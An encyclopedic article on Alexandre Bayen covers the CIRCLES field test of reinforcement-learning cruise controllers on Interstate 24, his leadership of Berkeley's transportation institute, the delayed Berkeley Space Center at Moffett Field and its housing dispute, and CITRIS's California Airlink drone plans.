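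A small computer in each Rogue then chose the settings of the factory adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed unless it needs to slow for the car in front. The computer received the car's own speed, the target from the server, the current cruise-control settings and a yes-or-no signal showing whether a car was within about 80 meters, but it did not receive the distance to that car. Since Nissan's system did not accept outside commands, the team built a circuit board that imitated presses of the steering-wheel buttons.

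*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team trained these controllers. In the training simulator, the lead car replayed 8.8 hours of real driving on Interstate 24, followed by the automated car and then simulated human drivers. The reward fell with harsh acceleration, deviation from the target speed and fuel use, with a further penalty for following too closely or falling too far behind. The simulator had only one lane, so it left out most of what other drivers might do when a gap opens.

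#### Keeping a safe distance

In the Rogues, the factory cruise control maintained the following distance. The learned controller could choose among the cruise control's three settings, roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2 seconds behind the car ahead, or about 32 to 54 meters at 60 miles an hour. The software also kept the requested speed between 20 and 73 miles an hour, and no more than 15 miles an hour below or 5 above the car's recent speed.

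A Toyota RAV4 used a different controller, which set the acceleration directly and therefore bypassed the factory system's own acceleration commands. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, give its speed limit as

*v*safe = √(2*B*[*h* − *s*₀ + *v*ahead²/(2*B*ahead)]),

where *B* and *B*ahead are the hardest braking that the two cars can manage and *s*₀ is a safety margin. The formula follows from comparing stopping distances. If the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, the automated car must be able to stop within the gap, less the margin, plus the distance the other car covers while stopping. With a gap of 30 meters, a margin of 5, a car ahead doing 20 meters a second and braking of 6 meters per second squared for both, the limit is about 26 meters a second.

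The controller computed three accelerations, one to keep to this limit, one to reach the target speed and one to anticipate the car ahead, and always applied the lowest. As in the landing study, the design covered the worst case and came with a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee assumes that the car starts at a safe distance and that nobody cuts in dangerously. It also depends on the radar, which lost track of the car ahead several times during the experiment, so the team had to add rules for estimating the gap until the signal returned.

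Every car had a human driver, who steered and could take over. The organizers hired more than 150 people, including students, security guards and delivery drivers, and trained them to keep to their assigned route and lane. In the RAV4, a researcher in the passenger seat monitored the controller on a computer. In slow traffic the controller sometimes disengaged and could not restart below 20 miles an hour, so the driver was asked to follow its commands manually with the researcher's help.

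#### What happened to the waves

The test coincided with the opening of I-24 MOTION, a four-mile section of the freeway with 276 cameras on tall poles. Software tracked every vehicle from camera to camera and joined the footage into continuous paths, so the researchers could study the other drivers as well as their own cars.

Hayat and colleagues used these recordings to follow the RAV4 through a wave on the morning of November 16. They measured the variance of speed, which is high when cars keep speeding up and slowing down. Over the 1,400 meters in front of the RAV4 it was 19.6 m²/s², and over the 400 meters behind it was 9.4, or 52 percent lower. The benefit faded with distance:

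| Length of road behind the RAV4 | Speed variance compared with the 1,400 meters in front |
|---|---|
| 200 m | 58% lower |
| 400 m | 52% lower |
| 600 m | 52% lower |
| 800 m | 41% lower |
| 1,000 m | 22% lower |
| 1,200 m | 11% lower |
| 1,400 m | 5% higher |

This is the best published evidence that one car can damp a wave on an open freeway. Cars in front of the RAV4 were a reasonable comparison, since they were in the same lane on the same morning, and the wave persisted in another lane that had no automated car. But it was a single wave, and waves can also weaken by themselves. The smoothing had largely worn off after a kilometer, which suggests that a freeway would need automated cars at fairly regular intervals.

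#### Simulated and measured fuel savings

In Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022), Seibold predicted that the cars would significantly reduce fuel consumption, including for the drivers around them, but would not eliminate congestion. Simulations supported the fuel prediction. In one described by Lee and colleagues, a single automated car reduced the fuel use of a line of cars by up to 10 percent, and in another, eight reduced it by 24 percent. These simulations gave the computer the lead car's whole path in advance, which no real controller has, so the figures are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

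The field results are less clear. The researchers estimated rather than measured the surrounding cars' fuel use, based on their movements on video and models of typical vehicles. Lee and colleagues published maps of these estimates for two mornings but gave no overall figure for the savings. The controllers were active 38 percent of the time on November 16 and 78 percent on November 17, when drivers were more comfortable with them and the data connection was more reliable. On the first morning, a large area of high fuel use coincided with a group of cars whose controllers were off. The second morning had no such group and no comparably large area. Lee and colleagues also pointed to a wave that shrank as two cars with active controllers went through it, grew as four with inactive controllers did, and shrank again when more cars with active controllers arrived.

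These patterns are consistent with the controllers working, but heavy congestion may also have switched the controllers off. Cruise control tends to disengage when the car ahead brakes hard or another car cuts in. The area of high fuel use also overlapped an uphill section, where cars burn more fuel anyway.

*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a post by Berkeley's AI research lab, gives a higher estimate, with energy savings of 15 to 20 percent around the controlled vehicles. Even if that is right, it applies only to traffic near those vehicles, not to the whole freeway.

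The main difficulty is that the test had no matched control day, with the same cars driving the same routes in similar traffic with the controllers off. Demand, weather and accidents vary from one morning to the next, and over only a few mornings their effects could easily exceed the effect of 100 cars. The test can show that the system ran safely enough to complete five days in real traffic, and the recordings can show what happened around a particular car. Estimating the total fuel saved would require repeated mornings with the controllers on and off, preferably in random order.

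Bayen and his co-authors wrote in the 2024 paper that commercial cruise control focuses mostly on safety and driver comfort, and much less on overall traffic flow. Their own system worked mainly through cruise control that carmakers already sell. If larger tests confirm the savings, the main obstacle may be persuading drivers to leave a longer gap when much of the benefit goes to the people behind them, rather than the technology itself.

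## Leading ITS, the Moffett Field project and CITRIS

When Bayen helped found CIRCLES in 2019, he was also directing Berkeley's Institute of Transportation Studies (ITS). The directorship was the first of three posts in which much of his work concerned money, buildings and other people's research.

### The Institute of Transportation Studies

ITS at Berkeley is one branch of UC ITS, a University of California institute with other branches at Davis, Irvine and Los Angeles. According to UC ITS, the four branches have more than 250 graduate students, about 100 of whom finish a master's degree or doctorate each year. Much of the research is for public agencies and planners. Streetsblog California's *U.C. Institute for Transportation Studies Vies for Increased State Funding* (2016) gives the example of a Berkeley center that turns police collision reports into data on where pedestrians and cyclists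 get hurt.

The director runs the Berkeley branch. Its research centers have their own heads, so the director probably works mostly on appointments, fundraising and projects that involve several centers. UC ITS sets the priorities for the state's research money each year in consultation with the chairs of two legislative committees, the state transportation secretary and its own board of advisors, so the director does not choose them alone.

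Berkeley DeepDrive, a consortium with industry on machine learning for cars, started during Bayen's term. So did the Transportation Initiative at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which he directed from 2015 to 2018. After he stepped down, ITS Berkeley (2022) named Daniel Rodríguez, a professor of city and regional planning, as interim director. Scott Moura, a civil engineer, became faculty director of PATH, the Berkeley program behind the 1997 demonstration of automated platoons.

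The biggest change in the institute's finances came with Senate Bill 1, a transportation law that Governor Jerry Brown signed on April 28, 2017. According to Building California's *About SB 1*, the law provides about $5 billion a year, mainly for roads, bridges and transit. UC ITS receives $5 million of that each year, in addition to nearly $1 million in annual funding that dates from its founding in 1947.

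Some accounts call the Senate Bill 1 money the institute's first funding increase since 1947 and credit Bayen with a key role in securing it. The institute's own figures fit the first claim but leave out an earlier attempt to raise its funding. The California Assembly Budget Committee's *Subcommittee No. 3 on Resources and Transportation* (2016) shows that the institute was on a budget panel's agenda in May 2016. The Assembly later proposed another $3 million for it, but that proposal still had to pass a conference committee. If it survived, Senate Bill 1 brought the second increase since 1947.

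Prices also rose about elevenfold between 1947 and 2017. If the legislature really gave the institute nearly $1 million in 1947, the new total of nearly $6 million was worth little more than half that after inflation.

Bayen's part is hard to isolate. According to Streetsblog California, Assemblymember Richard Bloom steered the 2016 proposal through the subcommittee. Some decision-makers worried that it would leave less money for bridges and highways. Brian Taylor, who directed the UCLA branch, responded that research helps the state build and maintain infrastructure more cheaply. Senate Bill 1 also gave the separate California State University system $2 million a year for three years, as Goll reported for San José State University, so the legislature was not responding only to UC. Bayen probably argued for the money too, but he was one of four campus directors, and all four campuses benefited.

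### A second campus on NASA land

In 2019 Bayen also became a special adviser to Berkeley's provost, Paul Alivisatos, and director of the university's aerospace programs. His task was to plan what Berkeley would teach and study at Moffett Field, a former naval air station 47 miles by road from the main campus. The Navy closed the base in 1994, and NASA's Ames Research Center, where Bayen had worked as a doctoral student, took over the land. Since 2002 NASA has been turning part of it into a research park, which had about 25 companies, including Google, by 2023. In 2022 Bayen became the first associate provost for the project.

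Bayen was responsible for the Moffett Field project's academic plan but did not originate the project. The university describes Darek DeFreece, its executive director for the project, as the founder, and SpaceNews reported that the partnership had been in the works for more than 20 years. The developer SKS Partners leads the business side.

The university and its partners announced the Berkeley Space Center, a project of about $2 billion, on October 16, 2023. It would have up to 1.4 million square feet of research space on 36 acres leased from NASA. According to Sanders, who wrote the university's announcement, Bayen hoped that groups of companies would form around subjects such as future aviation, remote sensing and growing useful organisms in space. Students might spend a semester there, as they might abroad, taking three classes and doing research. Bayen compared the project to Cornell's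 second campus in Manhattan and thought it could grow into a campus over the coming decades.

Eugene Tu, the director of NASA Ames, said that having Berkeley next door would give NASA access to more students and to any laboratories the university might build. In return, Ames can offer the use of the world's largest wind tunnel, another that tests spacecraft heat shields, and NASA's supercomputers.

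### How the venture would pay the university

CEQAnet's *Berkeley Space Center at NASA Research Park* describes the developer of record, Moffett Partners, LLC, as a joint venture between the UC Regents, who govern the university, and an SKS company. NASA leases out the land, the venture constructs the buildings, and companies and government bodies rent most of the space. Berkeley gets a share of the revenue in return for what Sanders calls "its investment and partnership". The 2023 announcement didn't give the size of the investment or the university's share.

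The venture predicted that revenue would cover the center's costs and leave money for the main campus. It called this estimate conservative, though the estimate depends heavily on outside tenants. In The Real Deal's *NASA, UC Berkeley announce space center at Moffett Field* (2023), DeFreece said that Berkeley would occupy only about 10 percent of the research space. Under the 2023 plan, that left about 1.26 million square feet for others to rent. The university also expected income from research grants, industry partnerships and startups, which is even harder to predict.

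The cost is also uncertain. The plan has since grown to 2.3 million square feet, but the usual figure is still about $2 billion, or "more than $2 billion" in recent reports. At exactly $2 billion, the cost per square foot would have fallen from roughly $1,400 to $870, so it seems more likely that the total is out of date. The University of California's *Consolidated Capital Report* (2025) lists the center's cost as still to be determined.

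### Later than announced

In October 2023 the university tentatively expected construction to begin in 2026 and some buildings to be ready as early as 2027, subject to environmental approval. The partners allowed about two years for the environmental report, design and marketing. But the formal review did not start until June 2024, and the draft report took until April 2026.

By then Bayen had left the post. Victoria Coleman, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force and former head of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, succeeded him in 2025. She had been his senior adviser at CITRIS and was running Airbus's innovation center in Silicon Valley. Some profiles still call Bayen associate provost, but CITRIS now correctly calls him "founding associate provost". He therefore led the academic side through the announcement and the first part of the review, and Coleman was in charge by the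 time of the draft report and the vote on it.

Soon after taking over, Coleman told the Mountain View Voice that she hoped to have the Regents' approval in the spring of 2026, but it came in September. According to the UC Regents' *Notice of Meeting* (2026), a committee was to consider on September 16 whether to certify the environmental report and authorize sending the project to NASA. The next day, Urbanize SF's *UC Regents sign off on Berkeley Air & Space Center* (2026) reported that the Regents had voted to adopt the report.

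That vote completes the university's part of the environmental review, but NASA owns the land and must make its own decision under federal law. NASA had not announced a decision by early December 2026, so construction is very unlikely to start in 2026, and finishing buildings in 2027 no longer looks realistic. The project has time for a delay of this length because work on all its parts does not have to start until 2045.

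### The argument over housing

The report of April 2026 was a joint document, because the project needs a review under both California and federal law. NASA's *Draft Environmental Impact Statement for the Berkeley Space Center* (2026) sets out two versions of the project:

| Use | Proposed project (sq ft) | Reduced-density version (sq ft) |
|---|---|---|
| Research and offices | 2,000,000 | 1,100,000 |
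| Conference center | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Shops, food and workshops | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Student and faculty housing | 130,000 | 130,000 |
| Short-term lodging | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Total, rounded | 2.3 million | 1.4 million |

The "reduced" version is about as large as the whole project announced in 2023. A third option is to build nothing, in which case the existing buildings could be reused, with room for about 668 employees.

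Housing takes up less than 6 percent of the proposed floor area. The Almanac's *UC Berkeley's plans for massive Moffett space center raise housing concerns* (2026) lists 145 homes for students and faculty, 100 units of temporary lodging and nearly 6,000 new jobs. That is one permanent home for about every 41 jobs. The smaller version would have the same housing and roughly half the jobs. The report also covers a variant with more research space instead of student and faculty housing.

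Lenny Siegel, a former mayor of Mountain View, told the paper that he did not oppose a science center but that this one was "a real debacle" for housing and transportation. Mountain View and neighboring Sunnyvale have been trying to build enough homes to catch up with the technology industry's growth, and he said the project would undermine their efforts. He also expected commuters to clog the freeways and local roads. The environmental report predicts congestion at rush hour, though a light rail station is within half a mile.

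Kyle Gibson, a Berkeley spokesperson, replied that the university was "carefully looking at building the right amount of housing". It wanted enough homes for the students and faculty who needed them, but no more than they would fill. This is a reasonable way to plan university housing, but it does not address Siegel's point, because if Berkeley uses only a tenth of the research space, most of the new workers will have other employers and will need to live somewhere else.

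NASA had separately planned about 2,000 homes at Moffett Field with a private developer, which would have helped. Siegel said that project was no longer going ahead, and NASA said only that it was still considering how to use the land. Gibson said Berkeley had not taken those homes into account in its report.

Mountain View's city government was less worried than Siegel. Its formal comments, submitted the day before the comment period closed on June 10, covered traffic, utilities and water but not housing. A spokesperson, Lenka Wright, said that the project would only modestly affect the imbalance between jobs and homes, and that the region should address the imbalance through policy rather than one development at a time. The city also expects the center to bring in business. It cannot block the project because the site is federal land.

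In September, Urbanize SF gave a higher figure of up to 300 student and faculty units. This may be an upper limit, or the university may have added homes after the comments. Even 300 units would provide only one home for every 20 jobs.

Bill Berry, a retired deputy director of Ames who strongly supports the center, thought Mountain View would eventually have to take some responsibility for police and fire services, but NASA said it planned to continue providing them.

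### CITRIS and California Airlink

Bayen took over CITRIS from Costas Spanos, an electrical engineering professor at Berkeley who had directed it since 2014. The director sets the institute's strategy for research, entrepreneurship and public outreach, and coordinates its programs across the four campuses.

CITRIS gives early funding to projects that might become useful products. Bayen had benefited from this funding as a co-founder of SafelyYou, which uses AI to detect falls on video in care homes. His graduate student George Netscher created the system, and a CITRIS seed award in 2015 helped them test it and write a business plan. Staff can review a fall to work out how to prevent the next one. To protect residents' privacy, the system records no sound and deletes video without a fall within 60 seconds, according to CITRIS. Bayen was SafelyYou's chief scientist until 2018.

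As director, Bayen has put much of his public effort into aviation, though a good deal of that work began before his term. CITRIS Aviation began in late 2021 and brings together more than 60 experts from the four campuses. Bayen was one of the first researchers to join. On January 12, 2024, less than two weeks into his term, a student competition to design air links between the campuses was already choosing teams for its second phase. CITRIS's *Pioneering Sustainable Aviation* describes a program that trained 40 students as drone pilots in one spring and had added training in agriculture.

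California Airlink is more closely tied to Bayen, who is its contact person. It aims to become the state's first network for "advanced air mobility", meaning new kinds of flight such as cargo drones and air taxis. The air taxis would be electric aircraft that take off and land vertically (eVTOLs). CITRIS's *California Airlink* lists seven possible sites: the four CITRIS campuses, Moffett Field, and the towns of Hollister and Marina. The first route would connect Moffett Field with the Richmond Field Station, a Berkeley research site where the university already has federal approval to fly drones. Possible uses include medical deliveries, cargo and disaster response.

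Richmond and Moffett Field are at opposite ends of San Francisco Bay, with the San Francisco and Oakland airports between them. This makes the route a demanding test of the program's first goal, flying eVTOLs safely at low altitude alongside ordinary aircraft. The problem is also close to Bayen's doctoral work on arrivals at San Francisco. Airlink is still only a plan. CITRIS's description gives no opening date, budget or type of aircraft, and it names the Berkeley Space Center as the program's base, although the new buildings there have not been built yet.

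### Bayen on automated aviation and AI

The best-known line about the center's aviation plans is that this is "the decade of electric automated aviation" and that the center should be a pioneer of it. The line circulates as a remark by Bayen, with the San Francisco broadcaster KQED as the source. But in the university's own announcement, Sanders attributes it to Claire Tomlin, Bayen's former adviser, who by then chaired Berkeley's electrical engineering and computer sciences department. The university's attribution is safer, though both work on the subject and could have said something like it.

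Bayen has mostly spoken about AI's uses and the skills it requires. At the 2023 news conference, SpaceNews reported, he predicted that the center's tenants would have research teams working on machine learning, data science and robotics. He also suggested that aerospace engineers who had finished their degrees long ago could learn these subjects there. When CITRIS appointed him, he described his career as a move from the "IoT hype" (the enthusiasm for connecting everyday devices to the internet) to "the current era of AI", with self-driving vehicles as the result.

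In these remarks, Bayen does not take a position on how governments should regulate AI or on the risks of advanced systems. The closest his current work comes to public policy is Airlink's aim to develop "governance models" with local, state and federal agencies, which concerns who may fly where and under what rules.
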